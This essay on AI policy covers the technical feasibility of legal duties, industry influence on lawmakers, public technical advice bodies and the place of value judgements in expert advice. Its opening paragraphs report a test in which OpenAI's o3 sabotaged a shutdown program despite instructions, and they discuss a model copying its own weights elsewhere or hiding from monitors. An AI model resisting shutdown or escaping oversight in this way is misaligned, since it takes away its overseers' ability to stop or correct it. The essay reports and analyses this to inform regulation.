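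A shutdown safeguard is hardest to build for a system that resists being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown program, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The model was able to alter that program, but cutting the power to the server would still have worked. Engineers can therefore deal with this kind of resistance by putting the switch where the model cannot alter it.

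Shutting down a more capable system may not be enough if it has access to other computers. If it copied its own weights elsewhere, stopping the original would not stop the copy, and the company might not know where to look. The bill lists unauthorised access to a model's own weights as a loss of control. It also requires companies to report interference with a shutdown, or hiding from a monitor, within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but they will not become aware of hiding that succeeds. If a system interferes with a shutdown order, the main remedy is a second order. That could still help if it made the company cut the power, but the bill cannot supply a method that engineers lack.

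Two details of timing also weaken the requirement. The department's binding rule is due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but its voluntary standards for how to shut down a model are not due until day 180. And a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a minor fault, but it could also excuse a switch that failed in an emergency. The bill requires an audit after a shutdown but does not itself require a rehearsal beforehand.

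In late November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, because otherwise it lapses and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump said before the elections he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Giella also describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

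### Who decides what is feasible

Drafters have several devices for writing a duty when they do not know what engineers can build. Each gives the decision about feasibility to somebody different:

| Device | Example | Who decides what is feasible | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | Marking "as far as technically feasible" | The company first, then regulators and courts | Empty duty |
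| Outcome target | Data "free of errors" in the 2021 draft | The legislature, in advance | Impossible duty |
| Delegated standard | European standards for training data | A committee or agency | Empty duty until the standard exists |
| Delayed start | High-risk rules from December 2027 | The legislature, by guessing a date | Outdated duty |
| Review clause | EU marking code, at least every two years | The agency that runs the review | Outdated duty between reviews |

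Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*, use a standard method of comparing laws by how precise they are, how strongly they bind, and whether they let a third party interpret them. A feasibility clause keeps the duty binding but makes it less precise. The duty grows as the technology improves, without a new vote, but the company knows most about what it could build and has a financial reason to understate it. The clause works better when someone other than the company publishes what it currently requires, as happens with the EU's marking code.

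California has also tried studying feasibility before imposing a duty. An existing state law requires a senior official to investigate whether standards for tracing the origin of digital content are feasible and what obstacles they face. This avoids a premature duty, but nobody has to mark content while the study continues.

An outcome target is the easiest kind of rule for the public to understand, and it leaves companies free to find their own method. But the legislature has to know what is achievable before it picks the target. One compromise combines a target with a test of effort. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if they lack reasonable safeguards. Under the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of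 the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Regulators still have to decide how much reduction is sufficient. A company is not automatically in breach if one image slips through, but it cannot justify having no filters by arguing that perfect ones do not exist.

Legislators can delegate the details to a standards committee, whose members are able to judge what can be built. The committee may take longer than the law allows, as happened with Article 10. It may also settle questions that are not technical. For example, it can work out what it costs to halve the errors in a dataset, but how many wrongly rejected job applicants would justify that cost is a political question.

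A delayed start gives engineers more time, but the technology can change in the meantime. Article 10 is delayed by 16 months for hiring systems and similar uses. At the pace the United Nations panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow five- to 16-fold in that time.

Review clauses are supposed to keep a law's requirements in line with what can be built. The Kill Switch Act would have the department update its definitions every year, which suits the pace of the technology better than the two years allowed for the EU's marking code. But a review only helps if the reviewers know what has become possible, and most governments lack the staff to find that out for themselves.

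## Reliance on AI companies for technical facts, and the public alternatives

A lawmaker who cannot check whether a safeguard is feasible has to rely on someone who can, and the people with the most knowledge often work for the companies the law would regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested". Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, make a similar point about the academics and business leaders officials consult, many of whom have developed or invested in AI.

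When a company says it cannot build a safeguard, it may mean that nobody can or that the safeguard would be expensive, and a lawmaker may be unable to tell which. If the safeguard is merely expensive, a lawmaker who believes it is impossible may reject a workable rule. Companies can also exaggerate how well their voluntary safeguards work, which makes a binding rule look unnecessary.

### What senators heard

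*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At least ten of the 21 witnesses worked in the technology industry or had ties to it, and some of their testimony made AI seem more capable. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. Two months later Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

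Other testimony made limits on AI seem less feasible. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image in May 2023, four months before Dally testified. Leach presents it as an industry idea that senators took up. Booker may have heard it from the industry somewhere else, or he may have used a cliché.

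Blumenthal also said he did not think a pause in AI development would happen, because companies were in a "gold rush". A senator is well placed to make that forecast, since it concerns business and politics and does not depend on any technical claim. Leach's paper is a close reading of selected quotations, so it illustrates how claims might pass from witnesses to senators but does not measure how often they do. Leach also repeats the view that AI will never live up to the industry's promises, which is itself a feasibility claim and looks weaker after AI's results in mathematics this year.

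### How companies influence policy

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) about which kinds of company influence mattered most. The experts were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the US, EU and UK.

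| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies people discuss) | 15 | Saying that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
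| Status | 7 | Presenting "builders" as the people who really understand AI |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending many comments on a federal risk framework |

The experts worried more about what policymakers hear, and from whom, than about donations and gifts, which only four of them said were important at the time. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more statistics than anyone else and can produce new ones. A lawmaker who argues on those terms will probably lose, even if the real disagreement is about how much risk the public should bear.

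The counts measure expert opinion rather than actual effects on policy. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers, and the sample excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. Wei and colleagues use "capture" only where company influence produces a policy against the public interest, so a company that persuades Congress to drop an unworkable rule has influenced it without capturing it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and accuse governments of complicity.

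The same former staffer said in an interview that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If companies pay for the experts, this looks like influence. But some extreme proposals are unworkable, and a good adviser would say so no matter who paid them.

### Written comments and lobbying

Businesses cite fewer sources than universities and civil society groups in their written comments on US AI policy, which suggests that if companies dominate policy, it is probably not by giving officials large amounts of technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the citations and comparing comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about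 four sources, compared with more than nine for universities and civil society groups and between two and three for individuals. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

This finding is good evidence against the idea that companies flood regulators with citations, at least in public comments, but weaker evidence against dependence on companies for technical facts. A developer that describes the cost of its own safeguard may have nothing to cite, because nobody outside the company has the figures. Tran and colleagues suggest that commenters who cite little rely more on assertion or on their own authority, which is a problem when the reader cannot check the assertion. Their data also exclude separately attached reports and anything said in private.

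Public consultations attract few other participants. Aaronson and Moreno found that an Australian consultation on AI received 510 submissions, an American one 326 and a Colombian one 73.

Private contact is harder to study, but US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for political reform, adds up these filings. Its *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) lists spending for April to June 2026 of nearly $6 million by Meta, $5.3 million by Alphabet, about $3 million by Microsoft, $1.97 million by Anthropic, $1.25 million by Nvidia and $1.2 million by OpenAI. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists.

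Lobbying spending remained high in the next quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025 (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including tax and antitrust, and the companies do not all want the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. The filings do not record what the lobbyists said, so it is impossible to tell from them how many feasibility claims lawmakers heard or how many were true. A few companies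 have made such claims in public, where other people can test them.

### "Impossible" without copyrighted works

OpenAI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in written evidence published in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

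The wording combines two questions, whether text is copyrighted and whether a developer has permission to use it. Copyright covers almost everything people write, including text whose authors allow anyone to reuse it. A Wikipedia article is copyrighted, but its licence lets a developer copy it on certain conditions. Writers and publishers mostly objected to the use of their work without permission. OpenAI compared using everything with using very old books, and left out the options in between, such as openly licensed text and text that a developer pays for.

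Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested one of those options in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and the transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Checking permission took a lot of work because people often repost copyrighted material under a licence they have no right to grant. For web pages, the researchers manually checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text.

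They then trained two models with seven billion weights each, one on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. They compared these with models of the same size that other developers had trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text. The one-trillion-token model scored higher than the comparison models on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on coding and academic knowledge and worse on two tests of common sense, probably because hobby sites and personal blogs rarely carry an open licence. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023.

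So a developer can build a useful language model without using unlicensed copyrighted text. Anyone who understood OpenAI to be denying that was misled. But the experiment does not refute OpenAI's literal claim, because the openly licensed text is still largely copyrighted and because Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in its family and well behind GPT-4, was never a leading model.

The results also suggest why scaling up would be difficult. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Common Pile models on most tests. To reach even two trillion tokens, the researchers had to reuse some sources up to 16 times, and a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. Nobody has shown that a frontier model could be trained on openly licensed text alone.

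The Common Pile did not test another option, which is paying for text. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. That would be a huge expense for a university, but perhaps not for the largest AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, though the payment covered past copying and was not a licence for future training. "Impossible" may therefore have meant "very expensive", and whether AI companies should bear that expense is a political question.

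OpenAI's claim did not persuade the committee, whose February 2024 report said that copyright law was failing to protect creators and that the government had a duty to act. The peers could not have trained a model to test the claim, but they could still see that the company was asking to use other people's work for free.

### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

US carmakers made a similar claim about the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. The amendments required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975.

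Congress had prepared for a dispute about feasibility by allowing carmakers to request a one-year delay and having the National Academy of Sciences study what was achievable. In January 1972 the academy reported that the necessary technology was not yet available, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused the delay that May. In February 1973 a federal court told the agency to reconsider, partly because it had not adequately explained why it disagreed with the academy. The agency then granted the delay and set looser interim limits.

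By the end of 1972, Honda had developed a cleaner-burning engine that passed EPA tests at the 1975 emissions limits without a catalytic converter. In 1973 the EPA tested a large Chevrolet that Honda had fitted with the same technology, and it also met the limits. This weakened any objection from American carmakers that the technology would work only in small cars like Honda's.

Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases, and production did not stop. But Congress and the EPA kept postponing the full limits. The hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, with some exceptions. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and national rules did not return to the original figure until the 1990s.

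The carmakers were wrong to say the limits threatened their industry, but at least partly right about the deadline. The academy's caution in 1972 was also reasonable, although Honda's results soon made it outdated. Without the deadline, carmakers would probably have adopted the converter later, since buyers had little reason to pay extra for cleaner air that everyone would share.

Industry is sometimes right about technical limits. In 1990 California required that zero-emission cars make up 2% of large manufacturers' sales there in 1998. Carmakers said that batteries were not ready, and in 1996 the state agreed and dropped the 1998 target. Opponents of regulation can cite this case in response to the catalytic converter, the example supporters tend to remember.

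### Questions to ask about any claim of impossibility

Both cases suggest questions that a lawmaker can ask without technical training. The table applies them to three claims, including the currently true claim that nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

| Question | Training a leading model only on text used with permission | Meeting the 1975 exhaust limits | Recalling a downloaded model |
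|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible at what cost? | Licences might cost billions of dollars | Carmakers needed new parts and unleaded petrol | No amount of money would find every copy |
| At what quality? | Small models work; nobody has shown a leading one | Cars could meet looser limits in 1975 | Removing most copies is not enough, because people can copy the rest |
| By when? | OpenAI spoke only of "today's" models | Most cars needed about five more years | Nobody has a credible date |
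| Who has tried? | Researchers with small training budgets | Honda, successfully | Nobody has shown a method that works |

If something is truly impossible, the answers to all the questions will be much the same, as in the last column. The answers will start to differ if "impossible" really means "expensive" or "not yet", and a legislature can then decide whether to pay more, accept a lower standard or wait.

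Who has tried is often the easiest question to check, because a rival may have a commercial reason to answer it. Honda had a reason to advertise its engine that Detroit's carmakers lacked. AI companies also disagree about regulation, so a committee that hears a claim from one developer can ask its competitors to confirm it in writing. This will not help if the whole industry would benefit from the same answer. A failed attempt also proves little if the people who made it had a small budget or wanted to fail.

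Someone still has to judge the answers. Campaign groups offer to do so, and García Martínez cites company lobbying as a reason for them to brief lawmakers directly, but these groups have their own aims.

### Independent sources of technical advice

Several public bodies and programmes can judge technical claims without selling AI. They differ in speed and in how close they can get to the models:

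| Source | What it supplies | How fast | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) | Long studies with policy options | Often one to two years | It closed before modern AI; a new one would probably have to ask companies |
| US Government Accountability Office | Long assessments and two-page summaries | A year or more for an assessment | Mostly what companies agree to share |
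| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Short, peer-reviewed briefings | About three to four months | Published research and interviews |
| Placed fellows | A specialist working in a lawmaker's office | Hours or days | The tools the office allows, and personal contacts |
| Government AI testing institutes | Their own tests of models | Days to weeks | Mostly voluntary agreements with companies |
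| International AI Safety Report | A review of the research | Yearly, with shorter updates | Published research, some of it by companies |

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and it began work in 1974. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 reports, which usually set out options and left the choice to Congress.

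A 1984 study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment shows how valuable an independent judgement of feasibility can be. While the Reagan administration was promoting a missile shield in space, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in the study that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Carter had access to classified information, so officials could not dismiss him as an uninformed outsider. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study. After outside experts reviewed it, the office refused. The dispute made the office enemies among the shield's supporters. A new Republican majority in Congress closed the office in 1995, saying that it was slow and that other bodies could do its work.

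People have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment several times. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Offer Bill to Revive Office of Tech Assessment* describes one bill that had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor in the Senate. According to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), 34 House Democrats backed a request in May 2025 for $6 million to restart the office, about as much as Meta now spends on federal lobbying in three months. In September 2026, Moran again called for Congress to rebuild it so that members would have a source of information besides the industry.

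Other proposals in 2026 would build on what Congress already has. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, has drafted two bills that are meant to help with biotechnology but are broad enough to cover AI. The commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would establish the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team in law. The commission also wants more money for the team and better early warning of new technologies. A companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The commission published the Tech FUTURES Act with an invitation to lawmakers to sponsor it, so it was still far from becoming law.

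Some people see no need for a new body, mainly because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, already has a science team that publishes assessments of AI. CSRL, an advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, disagrees. Its *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* calls the old office an "unrivaled resource". To show that the GAO is no substitute, CSRL relies partly on the OTA's own 1995 report, which is rather weak evidence because the office was fighting for survival at the time.

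The GAO has a legal right to obtain federal agencies' records, which helps it assess whether a government AI system works, but it generally has no similar right to inspect an AI company's models. A revived Office of Technology Assessment would also lack that right unless Congress granted it, and the office's old pace would be too slow for many questions about AI. A two-year study of what models can do would be out of date before it was published, though a two-year study of how to inspect computer chips might still be current.

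The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works faster by limiting its briefings to a few pages that summarise what researchers know and where they disagree. Doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of them, with help from permanent staff and outside reviewers. The briefings suit a member of Parliament who needs to understand how AI watermarks work before a debate. The office does not test models, so it cannot tell the member whether a company's unpublished results are accurate.

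### Who pays the expert in the office

Fellows are specialists who spend a year or so in a lawmaker's office or a government agency, often paid by an outside organization. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. A fellow can read a bill the afternoon it arrives and notice that it requires something technically impossible, which is faster than any of the other sources can manage. But each fellow helps only one office, and may know a lot about language models and nothing about chips.

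The funding of AI fellows in government is disputed. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said this would draw attention to the risk of extinction and away from present harms, and pointed to the foundation's ties to leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies. That December Politico reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were helping to pay for the American Association for the Advancement of Science's AI fellows in the Senate.

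Neither report showed that a fellow had changed a bill to please a funder. But a funder can have influence without giving orders by choosing a programme that tends to recruit people who already share its concerns. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no budget or require outside money, so rejecting these funders may mean having no specialist. Congress could avoid the problem by paying the fellows itself.

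University researchers may not be independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. It also reports that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. A committee that wants an independent opinion should ask about such ties, although they do not make a researcher's findings wrong.

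### Who gets to test the models

Government testing institutes come closest to checking companies' claims directly. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Their staff can test whether a model can be made to help with a cyberattack, instead of relying on the company's account of the same test.

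This access mostly depends on voluntary agreements with companies. A company that dislikes the results could offer less time or less access for its next model, so an institute has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The British and American institutes also answer to governments rather than legislatures, so an opposition lawmaker cannot order a test from them. Both institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025 after a change in political direction.

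The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues write with the backing of about 30 governments, covers more than any single institute can. It also describes where experts disagree and does not recommend policies. But it reviews existing research and does not include its own tests of models, so if a company has not published a result and no outsider has been able to reproduce it, the report can do little more than note the gap. Its yearly editions also become outdated quickly, as its description of AI's mathematical abilities did in 2026, though shorter updates between editions help.

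Legislatures' advisers therefore tend to lack access to the models, while the testers who have it report to other bodies. A partial remedy would be to let these advisers see the testing institutes' full results in confidence, much as Carter used classified information in 1984. They could then tell a committee, without publishing trade secrets, whether a company's public claim matched the evidence.

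Some technical claims can be tested without access to an AI company's systems. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on openly licensed text without needing anything from OpenAI. The Mozilla Foundation and a venture capital firm funded the work, and several of the researchers worked at AI companies, but they published the data and code so that others could check the results. A legislature could pay for similar experiments on other disputed claims, such as how much a watermark costs to run or how often a filter blocks harmless questions. Testing claims about what an unreleased frontier model can do would still require the developer's cooperation, either voluntary or compelled by law.

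## Which policy questions need technical knowledge

Lawmakers who cannot judge claims about AI could leave the decisions to people who can. Technical deference means leaving a policy question to technologists because it involves technology, and some lawmakers have asked for this. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, quotes Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as saying that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines". Lieu wanted an agency with technical staff to set them instead.

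### Why leave decisions to specialists?

People without technical training may not notice serious mistakes in AI policy. For example, a ban on false medical advice and a requirement that detectors be 98% accurate both sound sensible, but a useless product could comply with either rule, and a drafter could miss this even after many readings.

A bad technical rule can also do damage for decades. In the 1990s the US generally allowed companies to export software only if its encryption was weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break. The government later dropped most of these limits, but many websites kept supporting the weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers to use it. Independent cryptographers had opposed the limits, but the government's own code-breakers had wanted them, so whether specialist advice would have helped depended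 on which specialists officials asked.

Legislatures already delegate a lot of technical work. For drug safety, they set up a regulator, tell it what to protect and keep the power to overrule it, rather than voting on each new drug. Delegation also suits emergencies, when legislators have no time to learn the technical details.

Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, accepts much of this case. He cites the disastrous 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, and a survey in which half of federal agencies said that earlier AI projects had failed for lack of expertise. But he objects that the government has given technologists most of the leading roles in AI policy. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, for example, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

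Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that planned a shared computing resource for AI researchers outside the big companies. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report contained detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it would solve. Whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI is a question for economists, and he cites market research that found it usually does not.

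This is stronger evidence that the report has a gap than that the policy is mistaken. Mittelsteadt does not call the resource a bad idea, and the market research may not apply to frontier models, which can cost more than $100 million to train. His remedy would also mainly add other professionals, such as economists and lawyers, without giving patients or job applicants a say.

### Specialists for means, the public for ends

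In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) want the public to have a larger role. They agree that non-specialists should not make technical decisions, just as nobody wants a diagnosis from someone without medical training. But they argue that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values, including which data to collect and what goals to give a system. They think the case for a public decision is strongest when a choice has large effects on third parties who cannot easily opt out. One of their examples is how safe an advanced model must be before its developer releases it.

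The "Democracy Levels" framework rates decisions by how much power the public gets. At level 0, a company or government decides alone, and at level 1, a public process advises it. At level 3, the public's decision is binding unless a procedure agreed in advance finds it infeasible. The exception is reasonable, but whoever runs that procedure has something close to a veto. A company could promise to obey a public vote on its safety rules and then avoid a result it disliked by calling it infeasible, much as it might use a feasibility clause in a law.

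The framework's answer to technical deference implies that specialists should judge the means and the public should choose the ends. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), a dissertation on regulating dioxins (a group of toxic industrial by-products), describes a traditional version of this, in which experts first estimate the size of a risk and others then negotiate whether and how to reduce it. It argues that values already affect the experts' estimate.

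*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument for that view. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis with complete certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Statistics does not remove the choice. Researchers often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real effect, but Rudner quotes a textbook passage to the effect that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

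Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* applies the idea to studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some unexposed animals also get cancer, so researchers must decide how much higher the cancer rate must be in exposed animals before they blame the chemical. A stricter standard causes fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Using more animals can reduce both errors, but in any given test researchers have to trade one against the other. A false alarm may cost a company money and a missed danger may harm people's health, so the standard is partly a choice about whom to protect.

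Some philosophers reply that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which takes the same kind of judgement. That doesn't seem to follow, because a scientist can be 70% confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Douglas makes the more practical reply that researchers make many choices before they reach a final figure, such as which method to trust and how to classify an unclear result, and that policymakers never hear about most of them.

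Douglas accepts that values cannot make a hypothesis more likely to be true, so scientists cannot treat their wishes as evidence. Values are relevant only to how much evidence scientists should demand.

### A 5% chance of a dangerous ability

Suppose evaluators estimate a 5% chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Should its developer delay release for three months to work on safeguards?

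Lawmakers would first need to know that the 5% is the probability the evaluators assign to the model having the ability at all. If the model had instead succeeded in 5% of attempts, it would have the ability, and someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

One simple way to decide is to compare the harm that the delay can be expected to prevent with the cost of the delay. The figures in this table are invented:

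| What someone has to judge | Figure | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the ability | 5% | AI evaluators |
| Chance that someone then uses it to cause a catastrophe | 10% | Virologists and security analysts |
| Share of that danger that the delay would remove | 80% | Engineers, and people who know what rival companies plan |
| How bad the catastrophe would be compared with the delay | A value judgement | Nobody has special authority |

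Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.4%, or 1 in 250, so the delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 250 times as bad as the delay. If the delay only means waiting for a slightly better chatbot, most people would probably say that a pandemic is far more than 250 times as bad. The answer is less obvious if the model would speed up cancer research, or if a rival is about to release a model with the same ability. If the delay would remove only 8% of the danger because of the rival's plans, the catastrophe would have to be more than 2,500 times as bad to justify it.

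AI specialists have a strong claim to supply only the first figure and part of the third. People can also dispute whether to multiply the figures at all, because some would pay extra to avoid any chance of an irreversible disaster.

The first figure also contains value judgements of the kind that Rudner and Douglas describe. To reach 5%, the evaluators had to decide how long to try to draw out the ability and whether a nearly correct answer counted. More cautious evaluators might have reported 15% from the same test, and less cautious ones 1%. At 15%, the delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe is about 83 times as bad, and at 1%, 1,250 times. A legislature that hears only "5%" cannot see how much the evaluators' caution affected the result. If the evaluators report the range and the choices behind it, non-specialists can decide for themselves how cautious to be.

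Lawmakers can still leave the means to specialists, as long as the specialists disclose where they had to choose. Douglas argues that scientists should weigh the consequences of their own errors. This could increase scientists' power, and it does not by itself let the public make those choices.

A confident forecast can also hide a choice. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) analyses 31 texts by prominent technology commentators and argues that the commentators' assumptions about AI's future reduce the room for democratic intervention. The researchers chose the texts deliberately, so the study illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. "Rivals will release it anyway" is an example of such an assumption. It is a forecast about companies and governments, on which AI specialists have no special authority, and a law that also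 covered the rivals could make it false.

### Sheep farmers and the deficit model

Leaving the facts to specialists assumes that specialists know all the relevant facts. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on the public understanding of science. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne attributes the report to a widespread anxiety that the public was unable or unwilling to understand correct messages about risk. This outlook became known as the deficit model, and Wynne used the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident to argue against it.

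In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England and on other British uplands. Officials called the effects negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst areas for three weeks. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the ban. Officials had found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs lose half their caesium every 12 days, so the level should have fallen below the limit in about a week and below half the limit in three weeks.

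The arithmetic was right, but the assumption that the lambs would stop eating caesium was wrong. Scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which trap it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants kept absorbing caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions affected about 9,000 farms across the UK at first, and the last ones ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

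The farmers knew a lot about sheep, though they had not predicted how caesium would behave in peat. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce the contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the lambs would have stripped the little there was within days.

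Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex. A reactor fire there in 1957 had released radioactivity, and the authorities had kept much about it secret. Scientists insisted that the mix of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield alone were wrong, but they had good reason to doubt experts who had already been overconfident twice that summer, and a clearer explanation of the isotopes would not have removed that reason.

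Wynne concludes that people's response to scientific advice depends on their relationship with the institutions that give it, as well as on what they understand. The case is good evidence that the deficit model is incomplete, but it does not prove that information is useless or that local people are usually right. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book that took Wynne's study as a model, calls it "hardly surprising" that local people had trouble with the science and distrusted experts.

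Farmers' knowledge could have improved the response in 1986, but ending the restrictions required a technical assessment. For two decades farmers and other groups mostly preferred to keep testing the sheep, partly because it reassured customers. Then the Food Standards Agency estimated that people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level. According to Nisbet, officials had "retained without question" a limit suited to the immediate aftermath of the accident.

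People who work alongside AI systems can have the same kind of knowledge as the farmers. A nurse may know that nobody on a night shift has time to check a chatbot's advice. If so, a safeguard that relies on staff to check it will fail, even if it worked well in a test.

### Patients who learned the science

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who already had their expertise, American AIDS activists had to acquire much of theirs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they gained credibility with researchers. They learned the language of medical research, established themselves as representatives of the patients, tied ethical arguments to scientific ones, and took sides in disputes that researchers were already having.

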